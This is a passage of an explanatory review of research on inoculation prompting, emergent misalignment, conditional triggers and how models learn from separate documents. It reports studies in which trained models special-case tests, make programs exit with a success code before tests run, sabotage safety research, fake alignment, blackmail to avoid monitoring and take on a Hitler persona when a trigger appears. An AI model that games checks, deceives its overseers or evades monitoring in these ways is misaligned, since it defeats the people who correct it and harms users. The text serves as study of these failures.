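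The reason does not have to be innocent. An ordinary assistant told to play a malicious one might also write flawed code, so the flaw is weak evidence of how it behaves without that instruction. The prompt explains the flawed code, as the sprinkler explained the wet grass in the earlier example.

The comparison assumes that a pretrained model represents something like different characters and that training strengthens whichever of them best predict the answers, although gradient descent does not calculate these odds. It also leaves open which trait the answers imply. A member of Wichers and colleagues' team wrote in the same discussion that they had originally expected the prompt to turn cheating into obedience, so that training would not teach the model to defy its users. The team member came to think that the prompt mainly stops training from strengthening a "reward hacking persona", a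 character associated in pretraining with tricks such as special-casing tests.

Training a model on correct code with prompts that asked it to cheat did little damage to its coding. This suggested that obedience was not the main issue, since those examples should otherwise have taught the model to ignore instructions. Wichers later tested instruction-following directly and found that the mismatch between prompt and response reduced it in models trained on Reddit replies, but not in those trained on code.

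### Whether surprise alone is enough

A simpler explanation does not involve intent. Asking for insecure code makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the training pressure to learn them, so the model's other behaviour changes less. Tan and colleagues also offer this explanation and do not treat it as a rival to the first.

The main results fit both accounts. In the worked example, the educational request raises the probability that a helpful assistant writes the flaw from 2% to 90%, which makes the answer both less surprising and less informative about malice. The placebo has neither effect, so its failure also fits both accounts.

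The survival of the narrow behaviour is harder to explain with the simpler account. If the malice prompt only reduced the total amount of learning, the model should also have learned less about writing insecure code. A defender could reply that surprise must be measured separately for each trait. The prompt makes malice likely but does not reveal which flaw belongs in a given program, so the model still has to learn the flaws. That reply works, but it brings the account very close to explaining away, in which the prompt and each trait are alternative explanations for the answer.

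The unpopular tastes offer a sharper test, because telling a model it is evil may not make it more likely to praise an out-of-tune recorder. If measurement showed no increase, surprise at the answers could not explain the protection, whereas an increase would fit either account. The wording results need the same measurement. "You are malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective, and the difference in meaning seems too small to explain this. Perhaps "malicious" makes insecure code more probable because the word is common in writing about computer security.

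The two accounts make different predictions when a prompt changes one quantity without the other:

| Training prompt | Are the flaws predictable? | Do they still imply malice? | Surprise predicts | Explaining away predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher requests these flaws | Yes | No | Little misalignment | Little misalignment |
| Earlier answers contain the same flaws, without a reason | Yes | Yes | Little misalignment | Misalignment |
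| A program added flaws at random after the assistant had finished | No | No | Misalignment | Little misalignment |

Before training, an experiment would need to confirm these properties by measuring the probability of the code under each prompt and asking the model what the code implies about its author. The last row is the most useful because a random flaw is hard to predict but isn't evidence about the assistant's intentions. Even this comparison depends on the model accepting the stated reason, and a sentence about random flaws might fail to influence how a small model processes the code, as happened with some of the explanations in Hase and Bansal's experiments.

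### When the model writes its own training answers

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model generates the training answers itself, so a prompt can affect both what the model writes and what training associates with that output. These effects can conflict, because permission to cheat may make cheating more frequent.

A developer can generate answers under one prompt and train the model on them under another, which Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) call recontextualization. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, they generated answers with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers paired with prompts that allowed misbehaviour. This reduced specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while defeating its purpose.

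In an earlier experiment, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made the opposite switch. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes giving GPT-4o mini programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so a model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it. When the system prompt told it to pass the tests even by special-casing, GPT-4o mini did so 28% of the time.

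The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest solutions. They checked the 146 remaining examples partly by hand and removed two or three special cases that an automatic judge had missed. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers. The model cheated more than before on new problems from the same source. When they kept the prompt during training, the same answers made the model cheat less.

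The labels were right, but each answer also included the reasoning that led to it. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. The original prompt gave a reason for this attention to the tests. With the prompt removed, training taught the model to consider the tests without being told to. This is the reverse of inoculation, because deleting the reason for a behaviour makes it look like the model's own habit.

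The effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o mini, though its size and direction varied. Training on the same answers increased cheating in GPT-4o and decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. Commenters on the study proposed training on the final code without the reasoning to test whether the reasoning was responsible. Some also objected to the claim that the honest answers produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on dishonest ones. The ordinary training had kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, which by itself would limit how far the behaviour spread.

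### Reward hacking in production environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested framing in a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or in documents added to its earlier training. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those tricks. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before any test ran.

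Once the models learned to cheat, they also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Preventing the cheating stopped this, and so did sufficiently varied safety training. The third remedy was a line in the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. As with the educational code, the behaviour remained but most of its wider consequences disappeared. The models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but their final misalignment fell by 75–90%.

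Outside researchers could not repeat this exactly because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments, so three groups built their own versions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) let two large open models discover the tricks on their own. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests.

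| Study | Source of the tricks | Broad misalignment | Effect of the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Prompts, documents or both | Inconsistent | No measurable benefit from permission |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | The model's own exploration | Almost none | Almost none from a ban |
| Jose and Stastny | Prompts | Clear increase | Permission largely prevented it |

Jose and Stastny's result is the closest to Anthropic's. They ran the training five times per condition and scored each model on ten measures, including whether it would blackmail someone to avoid monitoring and whether it would invent evidence against a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without a mitigating prompt became more misaligned, but those whose prompt called cheating aligned behaviour scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

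Golechha and colleagues had less misalignment to prevent. The highest average across their six tests was 14.8%, mostly from one scenario in which the model could frame a colleague to gain influence. In that run, the model framed the colleague 71% of the time, but its rates on three of the other tests were between 3% and 10.5%. A prompt that asked the models to hack gave the highest average misalignment, which would contradict Anthropic's finding. However, Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that low rates and wide error bars made these results hard to interpret.

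Yudelson and Ivanov tried to make emergent misalignment *more* likely by telling the model never to cheat and calling cheating a sign of a broken, misaligned model. If cheating implies bad character, cheating despite such a ban should imply it more strongly. The ban briefly reduced both cheating and reward, but both rose again, and scores on tests of wider misalignment barely changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned the ban. The result is weak evidence against explaining away, because a statement the model ignores cannot change what its behaviour implies. Both models did become misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so they were not immune to misalignment.

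Yudelson and Ivanov suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model may have learned the many tricks their environments required as separate techniques instead of learning a general identity as a cheater. They also used no documents describing reward hacking. In other studies, such documents may have taught the model to treat the tricks as one trait with malicious associations. If so, there was little implied malice for any framing to remove. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that too little training could also explain the result.

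A developer using permission this way would like one general instruction to cover every trick that reinforcement learning might uncover. But in fine-tuning experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that general instructions to obtain reward by any means worked less well than specific descriptions of the behaviour. They suspect that current models cannot work out in advance what such an instruction involves, so the models do not show the behaviour at the start and training has to teach it.

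Jose and Stastny also tested whether the permission has to be in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults, and it came to describe hacking favourably, including in its own answers. Yet after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or a permissive prompt.

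This result fits poorly with both accounts. If the model's stated view determined what it learned, the documents' innocent interpretation of cheating should have weakened the link between cheating and misalignment. The documents also made the model start cheating sooner, which suggests that cheating was less surprising to it, so the surprise account would predict less misalignment too. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, even though they changed what the model said about reward hacking.

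## When the statement becomes a condition for the behaviour

An inoculation prompt appears in every training example but is absent when people use the model. It is therefore a feature of the training data, and the model may learn to behave one way when the prompt is present and another when it is absent. This can affect behaviour the developer wanted to keep as well as behaviour they wanted to prevent.

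Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on playful answers in French, and begins every training prompt with a request for a playful response. The developer wants the model to learn to answer in French, but not to be playful. The model could learn to always answer in French, or to answer in French only when asked for a playful response. Both rules fit the data, because every training example contains the request.

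Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call the second outcome conditionalization. They define a trait as conditionalized to a pattern if the fine-tuned model shows the trait much more strongly on prompts with the pattern than on a varied set of prompts without it. Any fixed pattern can have this effect on any trait, whatever the pattern means, whereas inoculation is supposed to suppress only the trait that the prompt describes.

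Wichers and colleagues' formula can represent both effects. Conditionalization lowers k, the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is absent, for every trait. Inoculation instead narrows the gap left for training to close, and does so for one trait. Suppose that two traits both start at 10 and that the training answers show both at 90:

| Training prompt | k | Unwanted trait the prompt elicits beforehand | Unwanted trait at test | Wanted trait at test |
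|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test prompt | – | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Fixed and unrelated | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed inoculation prompt | 0.5 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Many rewordings of the inoculation prompt | 0.9 | 70 | 28 | 82 |

The last row assumes a higher k because each wording appears in only a few examples and so gains little strength. Rewording the prompt then restores most of the wanted trait and raises the unwanted trait only slightly. But the size of that increase depends on how well the prompt elicits the unwanted trait. If it elicits only 20, rewording raises the unwanted trait from 45 to 73, because most of the earlier protection came from the low k.

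These values of k are illustrative. Wichers and colleagues measured values close to 1 in GPT-4.1 mini, which would allow little conditionalization in that model.

### Training prompts about honey and Venus

Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from the two 2025 papers on inoculation, using weaker models. They compared fixed inoculation prompts with large sets of reworded versions and with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They checked that the irrelevant prompts did not elicit the traits before training.

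| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Fixed inoculation prompt also suppresses the wanted trait | Rewording restores traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of traits, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capital letters | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
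| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

*Strength of the evidence for each effect, as Riché and Warncke graded it.*

For the French and playful answers, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Replacing it with thousands of rewordings restored most of the French but increased playfulness only slightly, much like the last row of the worked example. For insecure code, rewording completely eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. In most of the experiments, the wanted and unwanted traits returned together.

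Even switching from one ordinary system prompt to another could reduce emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke trained Qwen on insecure code under its default system prompt and tested it under "You are a helpful assistant." They found less misalignment than when they used the same prompt for both training and testing.

It is hard to say how much of the protection in each experiment came from conditionalization. Rewording the prompts might also slow inoculation itself, because the model takes longer to connect many different sentences with one trait. Rewording also leaves some fixed cues in place, since the reworded prompts share a meaning and the same formatting markers surround every system prompt. Some inoculation prompts asked for exactly what the training answers contained, including the narrow behaviour that counted as the wanted trait. Such a prompt leaves the model little to learn,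 so it can suppress both traits without conditionalization.

Riché and Warncke also ran each condition only once. The Spanish experiment is a clear exception to their general claim, because its irrelevant prompts made both traits spread *more* strongly to new conversations. They had no explanation for this.

### Why the earlier controls looked different

The 2025 papers had already tested unrelated prompts. Sentences about food or shoe size protected the restaurant-review model much less than sentences about ambiance. Neither a string of symbols nor a placebo prompt prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code.

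The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Wichers and colleagues compared an unrelated prompt with a relevant one, while Riché and Warncke compared it with leaving the prompt unchanged between training and testing. Both results can be true. In the worked example, the unrelated prompt reduces the unwanted trait from 90 to 50, while the inoculation prompt reduces it to 20.

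The insecure-code results are harder to reconcile. Tan and colleagues found that neither control protected GPT-4.1 against misalignment, whereas one of Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts significantly reduced it in Qwen. GPT-4.1 may be less prone to conditionalization, or the Qwen result may be unusual, since it comes from one prompt in one training run.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a more direct test on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained when the training prompt was still present at test time, so a change of prompt between training and testing cannot explain all of it.

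The meaning of the prompt therefore seems to matter most when inoculation works well, as Riché and Warncke believe. A fixed prompt can also suppress behaviours in general, by an amount that varies between models and tasks. This might explain why, in Tan and colleagues' work, a training sentence about Spanish also made models use fewer capitals. It doesn't explain why a sentence about capitals barely changed how much Qwen used Spanish.

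In a discussion of the results, one commenter was surprised that irrelevant prompts often reduced emergent misalignment more than they reduced the narrow behaviour that caused it. A reply suggested that conditionalization may first weaken traits that appear only outside the training task. If so, studies of emergent misalignment are especially likely to mistake the effect of a changed prompt for a selective one, because emergent misalignment is such a trait.

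### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues also tested new system prompts on the insecure-code models they had inoculated with the sentence about malice. The prompt "You are evil." easily brought back misaligned answers. "You write insecure code." and "You write secure code." also did so to some degree, although neither mentions malice and the second describes good behaviour.

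*Conditional misalignment* extends this to prompts with no obvious link to the training prompt. It trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same sentence about malice. The copies gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." and other harmless prompts, at rates of up to 31%. Misaligned answers were especially common under a prompt that encouraged the copies to offend politically correct people. The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not react this way to the harmless prompts, so those prompts alone cannot explain the misalignment.

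The same researchers also tested models trained on the dataset in which users request insecure code for a class. When they placed ordinary test questions inside a message about preparing class materials, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, up from almost never. This happened even though the message said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%, so educational requests in training data do not always create a strong trigger.

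Another experiment used 90 questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each question asked for an answer in an unusual format. The training set also contained 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave its name as Hitler when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and excluded one in which inoculation had failed.

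| Training | System prompt at test | How often the model gave its name as Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Without inoculation | None | 31% |
| With inoculation | None | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| With inoculation | The training prompt | Nearly 100% |
| With inoculation | "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

A prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. On questions that tested wider misalignment, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the training prompt, compared with 11% without inoculation.

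The result also depended heavily on the inoculation prompt. When the researchers instead asked for answers that a well-known person from the 20th century might have given, no model called itself Hitler under the ordinary test. The persona returned only with prompts very close to the training prompt. The second prompt described the answers more accurately, which may have made the condition narrower, but the researchers warn against generalising from two prompts.

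*Conditional misalignment* describes training as causing both a general change in a model's behaviour and a conditional change that depends on details of the context. Inoculation can shrink the general change and leave much of the conditional one, as the earlier Rescorla–Wagner calculation predicted. The paper cites Joseph Bejjani's small experiment on financial advice, in which the prompts that gave the best protection were also the strongest triggers when he restored them at test time.

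A model can learn such a condition without any inoculation prompt. In one of the paper's experiments, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had made fish a reliable sign of harmful answers. Clean examples can therefore improve a model's ordinary behaviour while tying its harmful behaviour more precisely to a condition.

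### Similar words and similar hidden states

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to its effect if "You write secure code." can bring malicious behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports a search for a better guide in the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of a network computes for a piece of text. The researchers recorded it at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its answer.

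One experiment fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, always with the sentence about a malicious assistant as the system prompt. The smaller models then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. A second experiment in the same study trained models on capitalised answers in languages other than English, with a prompt that inoculated against the capitals.

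For each test prompt t, they calculated the similarity

a(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the hidden state for a question under that prompt, and μ is the average hidden state across the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers then ranked the prompts by this similarity and by how strongly they brought the behaviour back, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

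| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Similarity of wording and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

*Rank correlation with how strongly each prompt brought the behaviour back.*

The second measure used a separate language model to compare the text of each prompt with the training prompt. Its failure on capital letters is unsurprising because some test prompts explicitly said not to use capitals, yet shared most of their vocabulary with the training prompt. Others asked for announcements, which may suggest capitals but shared little of that vocabulary.

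These correlations do not show that a similar hidden state causes the behaviour to return. A hidden state recorded just before an answer may already reflect what the model is about to write, so the two measurements may partly describe the same thing. Some test prompts were also direct requests for bad advice, so ordinary instruction-following could explain part of the pattern. To test for causation, researchers could move the hidden state towards the training average without changing the prompt and check whether the behaviour appears.

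For each model and behaviour, the researchers also chose the layer that best predicted the results, although they report choosing it on held-out prompts. The method could help a developer decide which of a thousand candidate prompts to test first. It would not generate the candidates, and a user may write a prompt that nobody thought to include.

### Training on less surprising answers

If a training answer is already likely under the inoculation prompt, the model has less to learn from it, with or without the condition. *Conditional misalignment* tests this by prompting GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly and everything else truthfully, then training it on its own answers under the same prompt. The researchers discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", so that training would still have something to change.

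The model gave no misaligned answers under a similar harmless prompt or a prompt with the opposite meaning, but the training prompt produced them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on answers from another model, Qwen3-32B. Obedience cannot explain these answers, because the training prompt instructed the model to respond truthfully and helpfully to anything other than trivia. In further experiments, training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Conditional misalignment also rose as the training answers became less probable under the model being trained, which fits the account based on surprise.

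Adding reasoning to the training answers also seemed to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers suggest that a sentence such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" gives the model an innocent reason for each wrong answer. But when they deleted the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so the written reasons can account for only about 3 of the 15 percentage points.

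These results may help reconcile the triggers with Anthropic's finding that permission to cheat reduced misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic trained its models on their own answers, which included reasoning, and reward hacking may be less strongly associated with malice than the behaviours in these experiments. Anthropic also tested the models without the training prompt, so its result doesn't measure how much misalignment the prompt could bring back.

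### Inoculation adapters and quarantine tokens

An inoculation adapter supplies the unwanted trait through temporary weights, so the training prompt does not have to mention the trait. Riché and colleagues argue that this should leave fewer accidental triggers for the trait. In their tests of ordinary inoculation, the trait could return when a prompt negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Training with a plain adapter left fewer such triggers, and they were much weaker.

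Across nine experiments, the plain adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Removing the adapter, like removing a prompt, takes away something that was present during training, so some of the wanted behaviour may have come to depend on the adapter. This would be conditionalization on something other than text, though the experiments do not establish that it happened.

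Riché and colleagues tried two modifications. In the first, small additional networks called gates learned when to weaken the inoculation adapter. In the second, complementary gates also controlled the adapter that was learning the main task. Both modifications kept more of the wanted trait than the plain adapter did, but they also produced more accidental triggers, slightly more with the first and substantially more with the second. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of any overall improvement over inoculation prompting remains uncertain. A developer also needs separate examples of the unwanted trait to train the inoculation adapter.

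O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to use a condition that ordinary prompts would not resemble. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary as the name of a "quarantine" mode. Because a new token starts with no meaning, it shares none with ordinary prompts, but it also elicits no behaviour, so it cannot inoculate until the model has learned what it stands for.

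They therefore added a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, they trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehaved in quarantine mode and behaved normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without the quarantine token.

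| Training of a model with 120 billion parameters | Risky advice | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with the same system prompt, no quarantine documents | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Quarantine documents, then fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.17 |

*Average rate of misaligned answers without the quarantine token.*

The first row is an unrelated-prompt control, because the word for quarantine mode had no special meaning to that model. The model did no better than one fine-tuned without a system prompt, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' controls but not with Riché and Warncke's. The protection came from what the documents had taught the model about quarantine. Documents about deception or misuse also helped, though they did not focus on risky advice. The models still carried over harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German.

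Yet ordinary inoculation, with 64 rewordings of its prompt, reduced risky advice further, prevented wider misalignment about as well and preserved more of the harmless features. The quarantine results also did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the training settings.

The new token did not confine the behaviour to prompts that included it either. Misalignment also rose when test prompts lacked the token but resembled the system prompts from fine-tuning. The ordinary words in those system prompts had accompanied the harmful answers as reliably as the token had. Controlling what a new token means does not let a developer control which of the surrounding cues the model will use.

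## Statements made in separate documents

In the Alice and Bob test, what a model learned in one stage of training changed what it learned in the next, but one of the names still appeared in every prompt of the second stage. A statement can also appear in a separate document. Suppose a developer first trains a model on an article explaining that an annotator labelled the hotel reviews by tone, and that the mentions of breakfast came from a form on one website. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the 100 reviews, without attaching an explanation to any of them. The article can affect what the model learns from the reviews only through the changes it made to the weights.

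Remembering the article would not be enough. A model can know a causal claim without using it, and different tests detect the difference:

| What the model does | Test |
|---|---|
| Recites the claim | "What decided the labels of the hotel reviews?" |
| Answers questions with it | "Would the label change if someone deleted the sentence about breakfast?" |
| Relies on the named feature | Label a complaint that mentions breakfast |

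A model could answer both questions correctly and still call the complaint favourable, because the questions direct it to the article and a request to label the complaint does not.

### Tags that mark a reliable source

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn which statements are worth using. They fine-tuned the open 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases, such as "xyz". Separate training examples defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random six-character tags.

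Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the training answers, so if one equated xyz with Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers. For example, the answers about abc were false of Socrates if one of these definitions equated the two.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. They then asked it questions about those aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. The model did better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 training runs. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

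The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well, so the tag had little effect on memorisation, but it affected how much the model used a definition to answer questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples.

Other versions of the experiment show how far the effect reaches:

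- It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. A weak version also appeared in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it does not require pretraining on language.
- The order of words mattered. On direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. This fits the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".
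- The tag could itself become a shortcut. When it was right for 95% of the aliases in the first stage, the model trusted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted them.
- On the direct questions, the model did best with a tag it had never seen before. The researchers could not explain this. It suggests that the first stage had taught the model to discount unreliable definitions more than to favour reliable ones.

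Another experiment used the words "is" and "isn't" instead of the random tags and skipped the first stage. The model gave the defined name more often after "is" than after "isn't", but the wording did not help it answer questions about the person's nationality or other attributes. This suggests that the ordinary meaning of a statement can affect what a model recites without affecting what it infers.

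### How one document could change learning from another

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the directions of the gradients. Let L_D be the loss on a definition and L_Q the loss on a question about the same alias. A small training step on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

ΔL_Q ≈ −η ∇L_D · ∇L_Q

where η is the step size. If both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1, a cosine similarity of 0.3 between them lowers the question's loss by 0.03, and a similarity of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01. The model could learn the two definitions equally fast and still improve three times as much on one set of questions.

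Before the model trained on the new aliases, the researchers measured how well the gradients of their definitions and questions aligned. The gradients were indeed better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. The researchers propose that training with small batches favours weights at which the gradients from different examples agree. Agreement between an unreliable definition and its questions would have raised the loss in the first stage, so training would mainly have aligned the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions.

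Larger batches weakened the effect, as expected if batch noise causes it, and training on nearly all the data at once removed it. But larger batches also made the model worse at every kind of question, so the result does not show whether batch noise is responsible.

Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and retrieves only the reliable ones. The researchers looked for evidence of this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. With the standard word order, the probe could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried from the activations for a question. The model is therefore unlikely to look up the tag each time it answers, though it may still store reliable definitions in a way that makes them easier to retrieve.

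Related experiments support the broader claim that separate documents can interact. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models could combine facts from two fine-tuning documents when answering a prompt. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting a fixed string in front of useful training documents improved a model's answers about their contents. Usefulness in their experiment depended on how often documents discussed a subject, not on whether the documents were correct.

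Stating a source's reliability in words seems to work less well, at least within a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions and advice from a source whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. With four options, advice that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and advice that is never right rules out the advised answer. Both models still moved substantially towards the advised answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. A model can make this mistake because it misjudges the source, or because it judges the source correctly but doesn't use that judgement when answering. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that measures these two failures separately.

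### Whether reading about causes is enough

A definition of an alias is simpler than a claim about causes. In 2022, AI safety researchers debated on an online forum whether language models would learn to use the causal claims in their training text. The debate began with a warning that larger models and more data might not fix "causal confusion", in which a model misidentifies what causes what.

The main example was a model that sees what people wear and buy but not the weather. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 80% of the time in sunshine and 20% of the time otherwise. Where 90% of the people in shorts are out in sunshine, the best forecast for someone in shorts is

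0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

It is 0.5 where only half of them are, so no single forecast is accurate in both places. As with the storks, the correlation also doesn't predict the effect of an intervention, such as handing out shorts.

One critic replied that pretraining text also contains a lot about causes, from research papers to everyday warnings that correlation is not causation. A model must learn some of this to predict the text, and might then apply it to new situations. People also get much of their causal knowledge from reading. Another participant objected that children first learn about causes by experimenting, such as by dropping things. The critic answered that this teaches basic physics, but people often make false causal inferences about more complicated matters until someone teaches them better.

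A defender of the original argument accepted that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, and that doing so would require some causal reasoning. The defender was less sure that models would use the same knowledge in their other predictions, and asked for experiments on when models internalise explicitly stated knowledge. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work with aliases is one such experiment.

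Another participant expected a model to learn both the causal account and the spurious correlations, because both reduce its training loss. This is a serious objection to the idea that training on the article will be enough to stop a model from relying on the correlations. The model can use mentions of breakfast to predict the labels in the original collection without contradicting the article, so training on that collection does little to make the causal claim override the correlation.

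Participants in the debate assumed that models mostly learn passively from a fixed dataset. That assumption fits current models less well, because developers now also use large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model's actions affect what it sees next. It still fits when a developer adds documents and then fine-tunes on fixed examples.

### One set of weights, two causal answers

A causal claim and a correlation can point in opposite directions. In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within every group reverses when someone combines the groups. Here is an invented example in which a hotel gives some guests a free breakfast, mostly to make up for a noisy room:

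| | Free breakfast: favourable reviews | No free breakfast: favourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Noisy room | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All guests | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Guests who get breakfast write favourable reviews more often than other guests in the same kind of room, but less often overall, because most of them have noisy rooms. If noise is the only common cause of getting breakfast and of how guests review the hotel, the hotel can calculate the effect of breakfast. Half the guests have quiet rooms, so if everyone got breakfast, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% would write favourable reviews. If nobody got it, 55% would. The effect of breakfast is therefore +10 percentage points, although the raw difference is −20.

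Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial worlds where observational and interventional evidence conflicted. The models read numerical records instead of sentences. An observational record listed the variables as they naturally occurred, and a probe listed them after an intervention had set one variable, X, to a chosen value. The model then had to predict another variable, Y, after a new intervention on X. In all 50 test worlds, a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y.

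Models trained and tested with only observational records got the direction of the effect right in 7 worlds and reversed it in 29. Models trained and tested with only probes got it right in 41 and reversed it in 4, which is about as many errors as chance variation in the records would cause. The two groups of models were trained separately, so these results do not show that one model can give both answers.

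Xun therefore took a model trained on both kinds of record and changed only what it read at test time. When it read both kinds, its average response was −0.09 times the true effect. Removing the observational records changed this to +0.56, with no further training. Adding them back gradually had the opposite result:

| Observational records alongside four probes | Right direction | Little or no response | Reversed |
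|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

*Number of worlds out of 37, all with the same trained model.*

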